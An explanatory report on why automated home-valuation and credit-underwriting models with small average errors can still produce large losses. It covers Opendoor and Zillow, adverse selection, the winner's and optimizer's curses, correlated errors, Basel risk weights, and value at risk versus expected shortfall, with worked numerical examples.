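# Why accurate automated valuation and underwriting models can still cause large losses

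## Automated valuation and underwriting, and what it means for a model to be accurate

An automated valuation model (AVM) is software that estimates a property's market value from data, without an appraiser's visit. Automated underwriting software decides whether to lend or insure, and on what terms, based on a prediction of loss. County assessors use AVMs to set the values used for property tax bills. Lenders use them to value homes that secure mortgages. *Quality Control Standards for Automated Valuation Models* (2024), a US rule that took effect in October 2025, governs this use. A few companies, called iBuyers, make quick cash offers for homes at prices based largely on a model, then repair and resell them.

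Firms tend to judge these models by their average or typical error, and many of the models do well by that measure. A firm can still lose a great deal of money using one. Zillow, whose online home estimates are probably the best known in the United States, closed its home-buying business in 2021. The explanation starts with what the models calculate and when in a deal a wrong figure begins to cost money.

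### What a valuation model does

The oldest method copies how appraisers work. They pick recent sales of similar homes nearby ("comparables"), adjust each price for differences such as an extra bathroom, and infer a value from the adjusted prices. *Vision-based Real Estate Price Estimation* (2017) treats this as a form of nearest-neighbour regression, which predicts an unknown value from the most similar known cases. The method depends heavily on plentiful and accurate sales records.

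Hedonic regression uses all the sales at once. The analyst assumes that price depends on features such as floor area, age and location, and estimates one coefficient for each:

log(price) = b₀ + b₁ × area + b₂ × age + … + error

To value a home, the software puts the home's features into the equation. Analysts usually model the logarithm of the price because some features change a price by a percentage rather than a fixed amount (*GenZ*, 2025).

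Machine-learning models do not assume that each feature has one fixed effect. A decision tree sorts homes by a series of yes-or-no questions (is the floor area above some figure? is the home near a station?) and gives each final group a value. Gradient boosting adds many such trees, fitting each new one to the errors that remain. According to *Fair Property Tax* (2026), the assessor for Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, used separate linear regressions for each township, tried both linear and machine-learning models in 2019 and 2020, and moved to one county-wide boosted-tree model in 2021. The office lists the model's inputs in *Does Location Really Matter?* (2025). They include floor area, age, school district, distance to transit, airport noise and a flood risk score. *Finding comps* describes how the office's staff still identify comparables, using the structure of the trees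 to find the past sales most similar to a given home.

A more flexible model can be less accurate than a simpler one. *Fairness Drift* (2026), a study of assessments, compares a hedonic regression with a boosted-tree model on the same sales. The regression was more accurate for the valuation dated 1 January 2023, the only test in which every input predates the outcomes.

Zillow publishes estimates for 116 million homes, using a neural network that draws on tax records and the listing databases that brokers share. The company warns that the estimates do not reflect unreported remodelling. It also publishes a range beside each estimate, whereas an iBuyer has to settle on one price. In Zillow's example, an estimate of $260,503 has a range of $226,638 to $307,394, or from 13% below to 18% above.

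### One home through an iBuyer

Opendoor's annual report for 2025 (*Form 10-K*) describes how the company, by its own account the largest iBuyer in the United States, buys homes. An owner enters an address online and answers a few questions. Software estimates the home's value and produces a measure of confidence in that estimate, and the owner usually receives an offer within minutes. The owner may then send photographs and videos so that the company can judge the home's condition.

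Opendoor's offer is lower than its estimate because the company deducts a 5% service fee and a further discount, the spread, which varies with how sure it is of the value and of the market. With a hypothetical 4% spread, a $400,000 estimate would become a $364,000 offer, before any deduction for repairs. The filing is a little unclear about how much people do at this stage. It describes the offers as algorithmic, with "limited human intervention", but also says that the pricing team reviews and finalizes each one.

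If the owner accepts, an inspector visits the home, and Opendoor may change its offer over a material discrepancy. At closing, Opendoor buys the home, largely with borrowed money. Contractors make repairs, and the company lists the home on its own site, in the brokers' databases and on property portals. Until the resale closes, Opendoor pays the property tax, insurance, utilities, maintenance and interest.

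The company pays for its model's error when it closes on a home. Until then, the owner can refuse the offer and the company can revise it. An inspection will catch a bad roof, but it won't reveal that the estimate is too high because the local market is weaker than recent sales suggest. The loss appears in the accounts later, either when the company resells the home or when it writes the home down because it no longer expects to sell it for what it cost. Opendoor recorded $57 million of these write-downs in 2025.

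When an estimate is too low, the owner will often turn the offer down, and the company loses a deal instead of cash. Opendoor's list of risks likewise includes low valuations as a threat to revenue growth and high ones as a threat to profit. Pricing software also guides the asking price at resale, and if that price is too high, the home sits unsold while the bills continue.

The company's thin margin limits how much error it can absorb. In 2025 Opendoor sold 11,791 homes for $4.37 billion, about $371,000 each. Its "contribution profit" was $150 million, or about $12,700 a home. This is what remains after the purchase price, repairs, selling costs and holding costs, but before interest and most overheads. It was 3.4% of revenue, compared with 4.7% in 2024 and minus 3.7% in 2023, and Opendoor's *Q2 2026 Open House* (2026) reports 5.8% for the second quarter of 2026. An estimate 4% too high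 on an average home adds roughly $14,000 to what the company pays, which is more than its average contribution profit per home in 2025. The business can therefore work only if overestimates and underestimates roughly cancel across the homes it buys, or if the discount is wide enough to cover the difference.

### What automated underwriting does

Automated underwriting combines a model that predicts loss with rules that turn the prediction into a decision. For an insurance policy, the prediction is the expected cost of claims; for a loan, it is usually the probability that the borrower will default. The rules set a cutoff beyond which the firm refuses applicants, and a price for those it accepts. *A Functional Representation of Credit Behavior for Probability of Default Modeling* (2026) describes the usual process in lending, in which the model ranks customers by risk, the ranking determines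 each customer's rating class, and the interest rate and fees depend on the class.

Consider an application for a one-year loan of $10,000. *Evaluating AI fairness in credit scoring with the BRIO tool* (2024) gives a simple formula for the profit on a loan book: multiply each loan by its interest rate, add up the results, and subtract provisions, the money that a lender sets aside for defaults. For a single loan, suppose that the lender earns 8% above its own cost of funds if the borrower repays, and loses 60% of the principal and all the interest if the borrower defaults. With a default probability of p, the expected profit is

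(1 − p) × $800 − p × $6,000

At p = 5%, the expected profit is $460. It falls to zero at p = 800 / 6,800, or about 11.8%, so a lender on these terms should set its cutoff there. If the model estimates 5% for an applicant whose true probability is 15%, the lender approves a loan with an expected loss of $220.

An underwriting error takes financial effect when the lender pays out the loan, but it is much harder to detect than an error in a house valuation. Every resale produces a price to compare with the estimate. A borrower with a 15% chance of default will probably repay, so the loan will look like a success even if the model underestimated the risk. The lender can detect the mistake only from the default rate across many similar loans, after the borrowers have had time to default.

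Lenders therefore test a model on groups of borrowers for two separate properties, which Burakov (2026) calls power and calibration in *The Gini-Bayes Connection*. Power, or ranking power, is the model's ability to put borrowers in the right order of risk. Calibration is how closely its predicted probabilities match actual default rates. If a model is well calibrated, about 5% of the borrowers it gives a 5% probability of default will default.

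The standard measure of ranking power is the AUC, short for "area under the curve". To compute it, pair every borrower who defaulted with every borrower who repaid. Let C be the number of pairs in which the model gave the defaulter the higher risk, D the number in which it gave the repayer the higher risk, and T the number of ties. Then

AUC = (C + T/2) / (C + D + T)

A perfect ranking scores 1 and a useless one 0.5. Many lenders quote the Gini coefficient instead, which is 2 × AUC − 1.

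Burakov gives an example of 115 borrowers in five bands, of whom 95 repay and 20 default. Pairing each repayer with each defaulter gives 1,900 pairs. The model ranks 1,192 of them correctly and 357 incorrectly, and 351 are ties, so the AUC is 0.72. This report adds two assumptions to the example, that the model assigns each band exactly half its actual default rate and that each borrower wants the $10,000 loan above.

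| Band | Borrowers | Defaults | Actual default rate | Rate the model assigns | Lender's profit on the band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24 | 1 | 4.2% | 2.1% | $12,400 |
| B | 36 | 4 | 11.1% | 5.6% | $1,600 |
| C | 25 | 5 | 20.0% | 10.0% | −$14,000 |
| D | 20 | 5 | 25.0% | 12.5% | −$18,000 |
| E | 10 | 5 | 50.0% | 25.0% | −$26,000 |

Halving every probability doesn't change their order, so the AUC is still 0.72. But band C now falls below the 11.8% cutoff, so the lender accepts it. The loss on band C equals the $14,000 profit on bands A and B, and the lender earns nothing. With a calibrated model that had the same AUC, the lender would have accepted only bands A and B and kept that profit.

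Ranking scores for real models vary a good deal. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), an audit of a financial technology lender, rebuilt a risk model from the lender's inputs and reached an AUC of about 0.67. *Credit Scores* (2024) reports a Gini coefficient of around 0.7 for a conventional credit score, equivalent to an AUC of about 0.85. The two figures are not a fair comparison of the models because they come from different groups of borrowers, and a group of similar borrowers is harder to rank.

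### What the usual accuracy figures measure for homes

The percentage error for a home is the estimate minus the sale price, divided by the sale price. An estimate of $412,000 on a home that sells for $400,000 has an error of +3%. The common accuracy measures all summarize a set of these errors.

- Bias is the plain average, with plus and minus signs kept. A bias of zero means that overestimates and underestimates cancel.
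- Mean absolute error is the average size of the errors, with the signs dropped.
- Root mean squared error is the square root of the average squared error. Squaring gives large misses much more weight.
- Median error is the size of the middle error. Zillow's *The Zestimate Explained* tells readers to line up the homes from the most accurate estimate to the least accurate and take the one in the middle.
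- The share within 10% is the proportion of homes whose estimate lands within 10% of the sale price, in either direction.

Median error is the figure companies most often publish, and *GenZ* describes it as the way the industry tends to evaluate house-price models. Zillow reports a median error of 1.83% for homes on the market and 7.01% for other homes. An iBuyer bids before a home goes on the market, so its model has no listing to use.

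A median is often a better measure than an average because one mistyped sale price can badly distort an average but barely changes a median. Researchers who do use averages often limit extreme errors for the same reason. *Fairness Drift* winsorizes its error measure at the 99.5th percentile, so any error beyond that point counts as if it were at that point. Extremes can also be missing from the data itself. *Optimised Support Vector Regression for California Housing Price Prediction* (2026) uses census data that record every value above $500,000 as $500,000, which makes the model look more accurate on expensive homes than it is. Large errors are likely on those homes because valuation errors tend to grow with price (*Uncertainty quantification in automated valuation models with spatially weighted conformal prediction*, 2023). These limits matter little for research on typical homes, but for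 a company that buys homes with cash, a tail error (a rare error far larger than the typical one) costs money whether or not the measure counts it.

The figures can diverge widely, as in this example of two hypothetical models. Model A's estimates are off by 4% on every home. Model B's are off by 2% on 95% of homes and by 42% on the other 5%. For each error size, half of the estimates are too high and half are too low.

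| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | 0% | 0% |
| Mean absolute error | 4% | 4% |
| Median error | 4% | 2% |
| Share within 10% | 100% | 95% |
| Root mean squared error | 4% | 9.6% |

Model B's mean absolute error is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 42% = 1.9% + 2.1% = 4%, the same as model A's. Its median error, the figure most often published, is half of model A's, so model B looks more accurate despite its far larger tail errors.

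Someone browsing for a home would get a better estimate from Model B than from Model A 95 times out of 100. An iBuyer would also be better off with Model B if it could tell in advance which estimates belonged to the bad 5% and decline to bid on those homes. Otherwise, it is exposed to Model B's large errors. On 1,000 homes worth $370,000 each, both models miss by $14.8 million in total. Model A misses by $14,800 on every home, while more than half of Model B's total error, about $7.8 million, falls on 50 homes. At Opendoor's 2025 margin, a single overvaluation of 42% would use up the profit on about twelve average sales.

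Even so, a company that bought all 1,000 homes at the estimated price, less its usual discount, would come out the same with either model, because the overpayments and bargains would cancel. But a company buys only the homes whose owners accept its offers, and owners are more likely to accept an offer that is too high, a problem called adverse selection. Errors can also fall mostly on one side. When the market turns, thousands of estimates can be too high in the same month, and the homes take months to sell. A median error of 2%, measured over all homes in an ordinary year, is compatible with all of these outcomes.

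## Theory: why the errors a buyer or lender ends up with are not average errors

A firm's completed deals are rarely a random sample of its estimates, because whether a deal goes through depends partly on the estimate, and therefore partly on its error. Economists and statisticians have described three forms of this bias, though writers sometimes use their names interchangeably. Adverse selection comes from what the other side knows, the winner's curse from rival bidders, and the optimizer's curse from the firm's own choice of the deals that look best.

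### Adverse selection, the winner's curse and the optimizer's curse

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) models adverse selection with used cars. Suppose that the quality of cars ranges evenly from 0 to 2, that an owner values a car at its quality, and that buyers value the same car at one and a half times as much. Every car is then worth more to a buyer than to its owner. But buyers can't tell good cars from bad, so all cars sell at one price, p. Owners sell only cars they value at less than p, and the average quality of those cars is p/2. The average car on offer is therefore worth 3p/4 to a buyer, which is less than the price, so nobody buys at any price.

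Akerlof applied the same reasoning to medical insurance for people over 65. When an insurer raises its premium to match the risk, healthier customers drop out, the remaining customers are less healthy on average, and the new premium is too low as well. In a 1956 survey that he cites, 63% of people aged 45 to 54 had hospital insurance, compared with 31% of those over 65. That fits the theory, though people also lose employer group cover when they retire.

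An iBuyer's offer has almost the same structure as a puzzle in Thaler's *The Winner's Curse* (1988). A company wants to buy an oil-exploration firm. The firm is worth between $0 and $100 a share to its present owners, with every value equally likely, and 50% more to the buyer. The owners know the value and will accept any bid that at least matches it. Most people reason that the firm is worth $50 a share on average, and so $75 to the buyer, and they bid between $50 and $75. But if the owners accept a bid of $60, the shares are worth at most $60 to them. That makes the average value $30 to the owners and only $45 to the buyer. For any bid up to $100, the buyer loses a quarter of the bid on average when the owners accept.

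Samuelson and Bazerman, who devised the puzzle, found that more than 90% of their subjects bid more than zero. Weiner, Bazerman and Carroll later gave 69 business students twenty tries each, with money at stake, and showed them the result after every try. Five of them learned to bid a dollar or less.

The winner's curse does not require private knowledge. Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, described it in 1971 after looking at disappointing returns on drilling rights in the Gulf of Mexico. Each company's experts estimate how much oil lies under a tract. Their estimates may be right on average, but the company that bids the most tends to be the one whose experts made the highest estimate. The winner's estimate is therefore probably too high, and the problem is worse when there are more rivals. *On Competitive Bidding*, a later mathematical treatment,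 showed that the engineers' claim holds well beyond oil leases.

Suppose several iBuyers bid on a home, each one's valuation errors have a standard deviation of 6%, and the owner, who has no special knowledge, takes the highest offer. The winner will have overvalued the home by 3.4% on average with two bidders, 5.1% with three and 6.2% with four. If each company bids 5% below its estimate, three bidders are enough to cancel that deduction on average. Real iBuyers use much the same sales records, so their errors are correlated and the true figures would be smaller.

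It is less certain how much the winner's curse hurts bidders in practice. Thaler reports two studies of the same Gulf leases. Mead, Moseidjord and Sorensen used a discount rate of 12.5% and found an average loss of $192,128 on each of 1,223 leases. Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau used a real rate of 5% and found that the companies made money, but that 12 of the 18 most active bidders would have made more by scaling down all their bids. In laboratory auctions run by Kagel and Levin, small groups made about 65% of the profit that theory predicts, and groups of six or seven lost money. Experienced construction managers did no better than students in a similar experiment. Software can lose money this way too. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2025) reports simulated auctions in which language models bid for an item of uncertain value and lost 2.54 on average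 with four bidders and 5.55 with seven.

In principle, a bidder can avoid this by estimating what the item is worth if its bid wins, instead of what it is worth on average, and bidding less accordingly.

The optimizer's curse can occur without another party. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The optimizer's curse* that if a firm picks the option with the highest estimated value, it should expect that option to be worth less than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased. Their example, reproduced in the reference entry *Optimizer's curse*, has three options that are all truly worth zero. If the estimates have a standard deviation of one, the highest of the three averages 0.85. With a standard deviation of 6%, the average is 5.1%, the same as for the winner among three iBuyers, because the calculation is the same.

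The two curses have different consequences, however. A bidder who ignores the winner's curse pays too much. A firm under the optimizer's curse may choose sensible deals but expect too much profit from them, a distinction Gelman draws in *The optimizer's curse* (2026). This becomes a problem when the firm borrows or expands based on the forecast.

A model's bias can be small across past cases and large across the cases that an optimizer selects. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) simulates a programme that assigns refugees to cities, in which no assignment can raise employment above the level that random placement would achieve. The usual evaluation method, in which a model estimates the benefit of placements that a model chose, still showed gains of about 60%. Of 55 papers on such decisions in the journal *Management Science*,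 53 used this method. Accuracy on fresh data, stable results and good calibration don't remove the bias, and neither does training separate models for choosing and for evaluating. An iBuyer that picks homes with its AVM and then forecasts its profit with the same AVM does something very similar.

### The average error on the homes a company buys

A short derivation shows how large the effect of adverse selection can be. Measure everything as a percentage of the home's true value, V.

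- The model's estimate is V + e. The errors e follow a normal (bell-curve) distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s.
- The company offers the estimate less a discount d, so the offer is V + e − d.
- The owner knows V. An ordinary sale would cost the owner c in fees, delay and trouble, and so would bring in V − c.

The owner accepts if V + e − d is greater than V − c, which simplifies to

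e > d − c

The company therefore buys only the homes whose errors exceed d − c. Its profit on each, before repairs and other costs, is d − e. To find the average profit, it needs the average of the errors above the threshold. For a normal distribution, this is

average accepted error = s × h((d − c) / s), where h(z) = φ(z) / (1 − Φ(z))

Here φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and 1 − Φ(z) is the share of the area under the curve to the right of z. Statisticians call h the normal hazard.

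If s = 6%, d = 5% and c = 3%, the threshold is 2%, or one third of a standard deviation. The value of c is in line with the discount of about 3% that sellers accept for speed, according to Tomasz Piskorski, a finance professor writing for Columbia Business School. At z = 0.333, the normal curve's height is 0.377 and the share beyond is 0.369, so about 37% of owners accept. The hazard is 0.377/0.369 = 1.02, which makes the average accepted error about 6.1%. The company planned on a margin of 5%, so it loses about 1.1%, or about $4,200 on a $370,000 home, before paying for any repairs.

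With a better model, where s = 3%, the same threshold is two thirds of a standard deviation. The hazard is 1.27 and the average accepted error is 3.8%, so the company earns about 1.2%. Both models have an average error of zero across all homes. With these values of d and c, the company breaks even when s is about 4.6%.

*Why is Intermediating Houses so Difficult?* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2020) gives a comparable figure from a much richer model, calibrated to sales data, in which owners search for buyers and an iBuyer competes with the ordinary market. In that model, iBuyers' market share collapses once the valuation error passes roughly 5% of a home's value. The set-ups differ enough that the closeness of the two figures is partly luck, but both place the dangerous level of error in a range that many people would call accurate.

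The derivation also shows that the company can't make more than 3% on any home, whatever discount it sets, because an owner who knows the home's value won't give up more than c. It could never have made the planned 5% from these sellers. Owners who must move quickly or who face high agents' fees have a larger c, so they are the customers who can make the business profitable.

### When large errors do no harm

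A company that bought every home would earn the same profit with Model A or Model B from the previous section, because total profit on n homes would be n × (d − average error) and both models' errors average zero. This result requires no selection and a linear payoff, in which each extra point of error costs the same amount.

Selection quickly breaks the link between average error and losses. Model A missed by 4% on every home, while Model B missed by 2% on 95% of homes and by 42% on the rest, so both had an average absolute error of 4%. Half of each model's errors were too high and half too low. Suppose a company bids on 1,000 homes worth $370,000 each, at a 6% discount to the model's estimate. With c still at 3%, owners accept only when the model overestimates their home's value by more than 3%.

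Model B has a lower median error than Model A, but it loses the company money. With Model A, the company buys 500 homes, each overvalued by 4%, and makes 2% on each, or $3.7 million in total. With Model B, owners refuse every offer based on a valuation that is only 2% too high. The company buys 25 homes, each overvalued by 42%, and loses 36% on each, or about $3.3 million in total.

Losses may also not be linear in the error. A company that runs on borrowed money may have to sell its homes quickly after a large loss, and the next dollar of error then costs it more than the last. The theory of shared errors and unwinding, which follows, covers this case.

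### The lender's case

A lender earns a small, fixed amount when a loan is repaid and loses much more when it defaults, so a sample of borrowers riskier than expected can eliminate its profit. Suppose a lender makes a $10,000 loan on slightly less profitable terms than in the earlier example, earning $600 if the borrower repays and losing $6,000 on a default. By the same formula as before, its expected profit at a default probability of p is $600 − $6,600p. The lender breaks even at a default rate of about 9.1%, makes an average of $270 a loan at 5%, and loses an average of $60 a loan at 10%.

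Now suppose that 1,000 people apply for loans and the model gives each a 5% chance of default. This is right on average, since 50 of them would default if all received loans. But 750 have a true risk of 2% and 250 have a true risk of 14%, and the model can't tell the two groups apart. A rival lender with better data can, and it offers the safe applicants cheaper loans. If only 125 safe applicants and all 250 risky ones accept the original lender's offer, that lender makes 375 loans and 10% of them default. It expected to earn about $101,000 on those loans but loses $22,500.

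Its calibration across applicants was perfect, and remains so. What has changed is who borrows.

Charging more to cover defaults can drive away safe borrowers and raise the default rate. To cover a 10% default rate, the lender needs $667 instead of $600 from each borrower who repays. If the higher price drives away the last 125 safe borrowers, the default rate rises to 14% and the lender needs $977. Akerlof described this spiral for medical insurance.

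If several lenders with equally good data and models price the same applicant independently, the applicant will usually take the cheapest loan, which tends to come from the lender that has most underestimated the risk. Borrowers may also know things that no lender does, for example that they are about to lose their job.

### Etzioni's account of Zillow's losses

Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, made the best-known version of this argument about Zillow in an article for GeekWire. He compares homeowners to company insiders trading their own shares. Homeowners know about the strong smell or awkward feature that keeps buyers away, while the pricing model is based on the number of bedrooms and past sales. They reject offers that are too low and accept those that are too high, so an algorithm that makes money in a back-test on historical sales can lose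 money in the market. Zillow had bought homes profitably for some three years before the losses. Etzioni attributes this to rising prices, which hid modest overpayment until the market cooled in 2021.

The derivation supports the claim about back-tests. A back-test that "buys" every home in the sales records at 5% below the estimate shows a 5% profit. The same model, equally accurate, loses 1.1% when it makes real offers. A 2% rise in prices between purchase and resale would be enough to hide that loss, at least before costs.

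In this derivation, selection doesn't always lead to a loss. With s = 3%, owners choose in the same way and the company still earns 1.2%. The outcome also depends on how much owners know. Suppose an owner's estimate of the home's value has an error with a standard deviation of 6%, the same as the model's, and the two errors are unrelated. The owner will then turn down some offers that are too high and accept some that are too low. The average error on accepted offers drops from 6.1% to about 4.0%, and the loss of 1.1% becomes a profit of about 1%. Etzioni's argument therefore requires owners to know much more than the algorithm. He concedes that they are sometimes wrong, but argues that they and their agents are much better informed about the house, the neighbourhood and the likely buyers.

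The argument is also hard to apply to Zillow because an error shared across its estimates could explain the losses too. If prices stop rising when the company expected them to continue, thousands of estimates turn out too high together, and it loses money even on a random sample of homes. Results from one bad half-year aren't enough to tell this shared error from adverse selection, though the two should produce different patterns. Adverse selection should cause overpayment in good markets as well as bad, and more of it on homes that are hard to value, while a shared error should show up around turns in the market. Etzioni sat on Zillow's technical advisory board when the company launched, but he used no internal information, and he acknowledges that outsiders can't confirm his account without Zillow's records.

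### What a firm can do, and what it costs in deals

The simplest defence is a wider discount. With c = 3%, the derivation gives the following results, where profit is per home bought and before costs.

| Discount | Owners who accept (s = 6%) | Profit (s = 6%) | Owners who accept (s = 3%) | Profit (s = 3%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 50% | −1.8% | 50% | +0.6% |
| 5% | 37% | −1.1% | 25% | +1.2% |
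| 8% | 20% | −0.4% | 5% | +1.8% |
| 10% | 12% | 0.0% | 1% | +2.0% |
| 12% | 7% | +0.4% | 0.1% | +2.2% |

With the weaker model, the company has to double its discount from 5% to 10% to break even, and it loses two thirds of its purchases as a result. At 12%, it earns a little on 67 homes out of every 1,000 offers, which is unlikely to pay for the staff. A company with fewer rivals loses fewer deals when it widens its discount, which is one reason Full Stack Economics, in *How Zillow's homebuying scheme lost $881 million*, expected Zillow's exit to help the remaining iBuyers.

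Even this modest improvement depends on the errors being normally distributed. The company's average profit equals c minus the average amount by which errors above the threshold exceed it. This excess shrinks as the threshold rises if the errors are normal, but stays constant if they follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and fatter tails. With Laplace errors of the same 6% standard deviation, the company loses about 1.2% a home whether the discount is 5%, 10% or 20%. With even fatter tails, a wider discount makes the average purchase worse, as happened with Model B. A company can't tell how much protection its discount gives without studying its tail errors.

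Better information reduces s directly. At a 5% discount, cutting s from 6% to 3% lowers the share of owners who accept from 37% to 25%, and the company is better off without most of the deals it loses. But a thorough inspection before the offer takes away much of the speed the owner is paying for, and Buchak and colleagues see this conflict between speed and accuracy as the central trade-off of the business. Inspecting after acceptance keeps the offer quick and catches visible faults, but the company then has to lower its price and risk losing the sale.

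*iBuyer vs Agent*, by Zhang, Lu and Gui, studies an iBuyer that makes instant offers without a thorough inspection and relies on what owners report about their homes. The paper uses a signaling game, in which one side has private information and the other draws conclusions from what that side does. In equilibrium, the iBuyer can earn more than it would by selling homes through agents, as long as it has enough market power to resell them at competitive prices. Without that power, adverse selection may prevent it from breaking even.

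Their remedy is to pay the seller partly in cash now and partly after the resale, by an amount that depends on the resale price, and to adjust the cash offer to match. The derivation above shows why this should help. If half of the payment follows the true value and half follows the estimate, only half of the error affects what the seller receives. The effective s falls from 6% to 3%, and the 1.1% loss becomes a 1.2% profit. This assumes that sellers value the later payment as much as cash, and some who want a quick and certain sale will not. Zhang and colleagues also consider a menu of contracts, a standard way to get sellers to reveal what they know through the option they choose. They find that it can be expensive and may erode profits for iBuyers with little market power. Their case study of large US housing markets suggests substantial gains from the hybrid payment, but this result was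 calculated from a model, not measured in a trial with sellers.

A company can also refuse to quote on homes that its model values badly. Suppose that half of 1,000 homes are easy to value (s = 3%), half are hard (s = 9%), and the company applies the same 5% discount to all of them. It buys about 126 of the easy homes and makes 1.2% on each. It buys about 206 of the hard ones, because larger errors produce more generous offers, and loses 3.5% on each. Its average loss on all these purchases is 1.7%. If it refused to quote on the hard homes, it would buy 62% fewer homes but make a profit.

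Simulations on apartment sales in Oslo support this. In *Adverse selection in iBuyer business models* (2022), simple rules about which apartments to avoid raised a hypothetical iBuyer's profit by one percentage point per apartment. Pollestad and Oust (2025) found in *Harnessing uncertainty* that a model's measure of uncertainty identified the apartments to avoid better than human judgement did, and led to both higher potential margins and more purchases. However, such a measure reflects only what is in the data, so it can flag an unusual house as hard to value but can't detect a bad smell in an ordinary one.

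Smith and Winkler's remedy for the optimizer's curse is to start from a prior, such as the typical value of similar homes, and pull each estimate part of the way towards it, further when the estimate is noisier. With this "disciplined skepticism", as they call it, the firm gives up only deals that looked good but weren't. The adjustment corrects the forecast for the firm's own selection of deals, but not for selection by informed owners. Some error remains after the adjustment, and an informed owner will still sell mainly when that error is in the owner's favour.

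## Theory: errors shared by many deals, and the cost of holding or selling a position

Adverse selection determines which of a model's errors a company ends up owning. A company can also lose money on homes picked at random if the errors on many homes go the same way. To see why, divide the model's percentage error on each home into two parts:

error on home i = m + uᵢ

Here m is the shared error, which is the same for every home, and uᵢ is the specific error, which is unrelated from one home to the next. A hidden crack in one foundation is part of uᵢ, while a fall in prices across the city is part of m. If the two parts have standard deviations sₘ and sᵤ, then the average error on n homes has the variance

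sₘ² + sᵤ²/n

Buying more homes shrinks the term for errors specific to each home towards zero but doesn't change the term for shared errors. The uncertainty that specific errors add to the average is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of homes.

Suppose a portfolio holds 10,000 homes worth $400,000 each, or $4 billion in total, with specific errors of 6%, or $24,000 a home. The specific errors mostly cancel across the portfolio, leaving an uncertainty of $24,000 × √10,000, or $2.4 million. A shared overestimate of 3% doesn't cancel, so it costs $12,000 on every home, or $120 million in total.

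| Homes | Total value | Uncertainty from specific errors of 6% | Cost of a shared overestimate of 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $400,000 | $24,000 | $12,000 |
| 100 | $40 million | $240,000 | $1.2 million |
| 10,000 | $4 billion | $2.4 million | $120 million |

The shared error is the larger problem for any company with more than four homes.

Shared error barely changes the usual accuracy figures. If a model's home-specific errors have a standard deviation of 6%, adding a shared error with a standard deviation of 3% raises its root mean squared error from 6% to only 6.7%. But it makes the uncertainty in the total value of 10,000 homes about fifty times as large. Even a correlation of 0.01 between the errors on any two homes matters at this scale, because the shared part of a 6% error then has a standard deviation of 0.6%, or $24 million on this portfolio.

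### Where shared errors come from

A turn in the market is the most obvious source of shared error. A valuation model is trained on completed sales, so its estimates are somewhat out of date, and an iBuyer also has to predict the price at which it will resell. If the company expects prices to rise by 1% a month over the four months it holds a home, and they fall by 1% a month instead, every resale forecast is about 8% too high. Buying in many cities protects the company from a slump in one of them, but not from a rise in mortgage rates, which affects them all.

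A change in the data can have the same effect. For example, if a supplier of property records started counting finished basements as floor area, the model would overvalue every home with one until somebody noticed.

The company can also create a shared error by applying a rule to every offer. An overlay that adds 3% to all offers, perhaps to win more homes, costs $120 million on the 10,000 homes above. The company also buys more homes, which looks like growth until it resells them. In the previous section's example with errors of 6% and a 5% discount, the overlay raises the share of owners who accept from 37% to 57% and the loss per home from 1.1% to 2.2%, so the total loss nearly triples.

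### Shared risk in a loan book

Lenders also face both individual and shared risks. Illness or divorce may cause one borrower to default, while a recession causes many to default together. The Basel Committee, which writes standards for bank supervisors, describes the model that international banking rules use for these risks in its *Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005). In a large portfolio of small loans, the risks specific to individual borrowers tend to cancel out, and only the shared risks materially affect losses.

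The model assumes that a borrower defaults when the value of his or her assets falls below a threshold, and that this value depends partly on one factor common to all borrowers, such as the state of the economy. The default rate that a lender should exceed in only a fraction 1 − q of years is then

N[(G(p) + √R × G(q)) / √(1 − R)]

where p is the average probability of default, R is the correlation between borrowers' assets, N is the cumulative normal distribution and G is its inverse.

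The previous section's lender gains $600 on a repaid $10,000 loan and loses $6,000 on a default. If it makes 10,000 loans with an average default probability of 5%, it expects a profit of $2.7 million. If defaults were independent, the default rate would stay within half a percentage point of 5% in 95 years out of 100, and the lender would make money every year. With a correlation of 0.15, the default rate exceeds 13.7% in one year out of twenty, and the lender loses at least $3 million. In one year out of a thousand, the rate exceeds 31% and the loss is at least $14.7 million.

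These figures assume that the 5% average is right. Banks supply the average default probabilities, so an error in the underwriting model carries into the formula. If the true average is 10%, the default rate in the one-in-twenty year is 24% and the lender loses about $10 million. The actual loss would probably be larger, because collateral also tends to lose value in a recession, which reduces what the lender recovers from each default. For this reason, the committee asks the more advanced banks to estimate recoveries for bad years.

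### Value at risk and expected shortfall

Two measures are in common use for summarizing how bad the bad cases are. For a loss L and a confidence level α, such as 95%, value at risk (VaR) is

VaR(α) = the smallest amount ℓ for which P(L ≤ ℓ) ≥ α

With α at 95%, the loss is no larger than the VaR in at least 95% of cases. Expected shortfall (ES) is the average loss in the remaining worst cases:

ES(α) = 1/(1 − α) × ∫ VaR(u) du, with u running from α to 1

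VaR is the smallest loss in the worst cases, as Acerbi and Tasche explain in *Expected Shortfall* (2001), so it stays the same however large the losses beyond that point are. The Basel Committee's *The market risk framework* (2019) less accurately describes VaR as a measure of "the worst expected loss", which is easy to misread as a ceiling.

Two hypothetical companies show the difference. Each faces 100 equally likely futures.

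| | Company X | Company Y |
|---|---|---|
| Futures with no loss | 90 | 90 |
| Futures with a loss of $20 million | 10 | 6 |
| Futures with a loss of $120 million | 0 | 4 |
| VaR at 95% | $20 million | $20 million |
| ES at 95% | $20 million | $100 million |

Company Y's ES is its average loss across its five worst futures. It loses $120 million in four of them and $20 million in the fifth. If each company has $100 million of capital, X survives in every future and Y fails in four out of 100. A manager who looked only at VaR would conclude that both had five times the capital they needed.

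VaR can also make diversification appear to add risk. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) illustrates this with two unrelated bonds that each have a 3% chance of default. At a 95% confidence level, each bond alone has a VaR of zero because its chance of default is below 5%. The chance that at least one bond defaults is 5.9%, so a portfolio of both has a positive VaR. ES doesn't have this defect, and the Basel Committee replaced VaR at 99% with ES at 97.5% in its rules for banks' trading. If losses follow a normal distribution, the two measures are almost identical, at 2.33 and 2.34 standard deviations, so the change matters mainly for portfolios with large tail errors.

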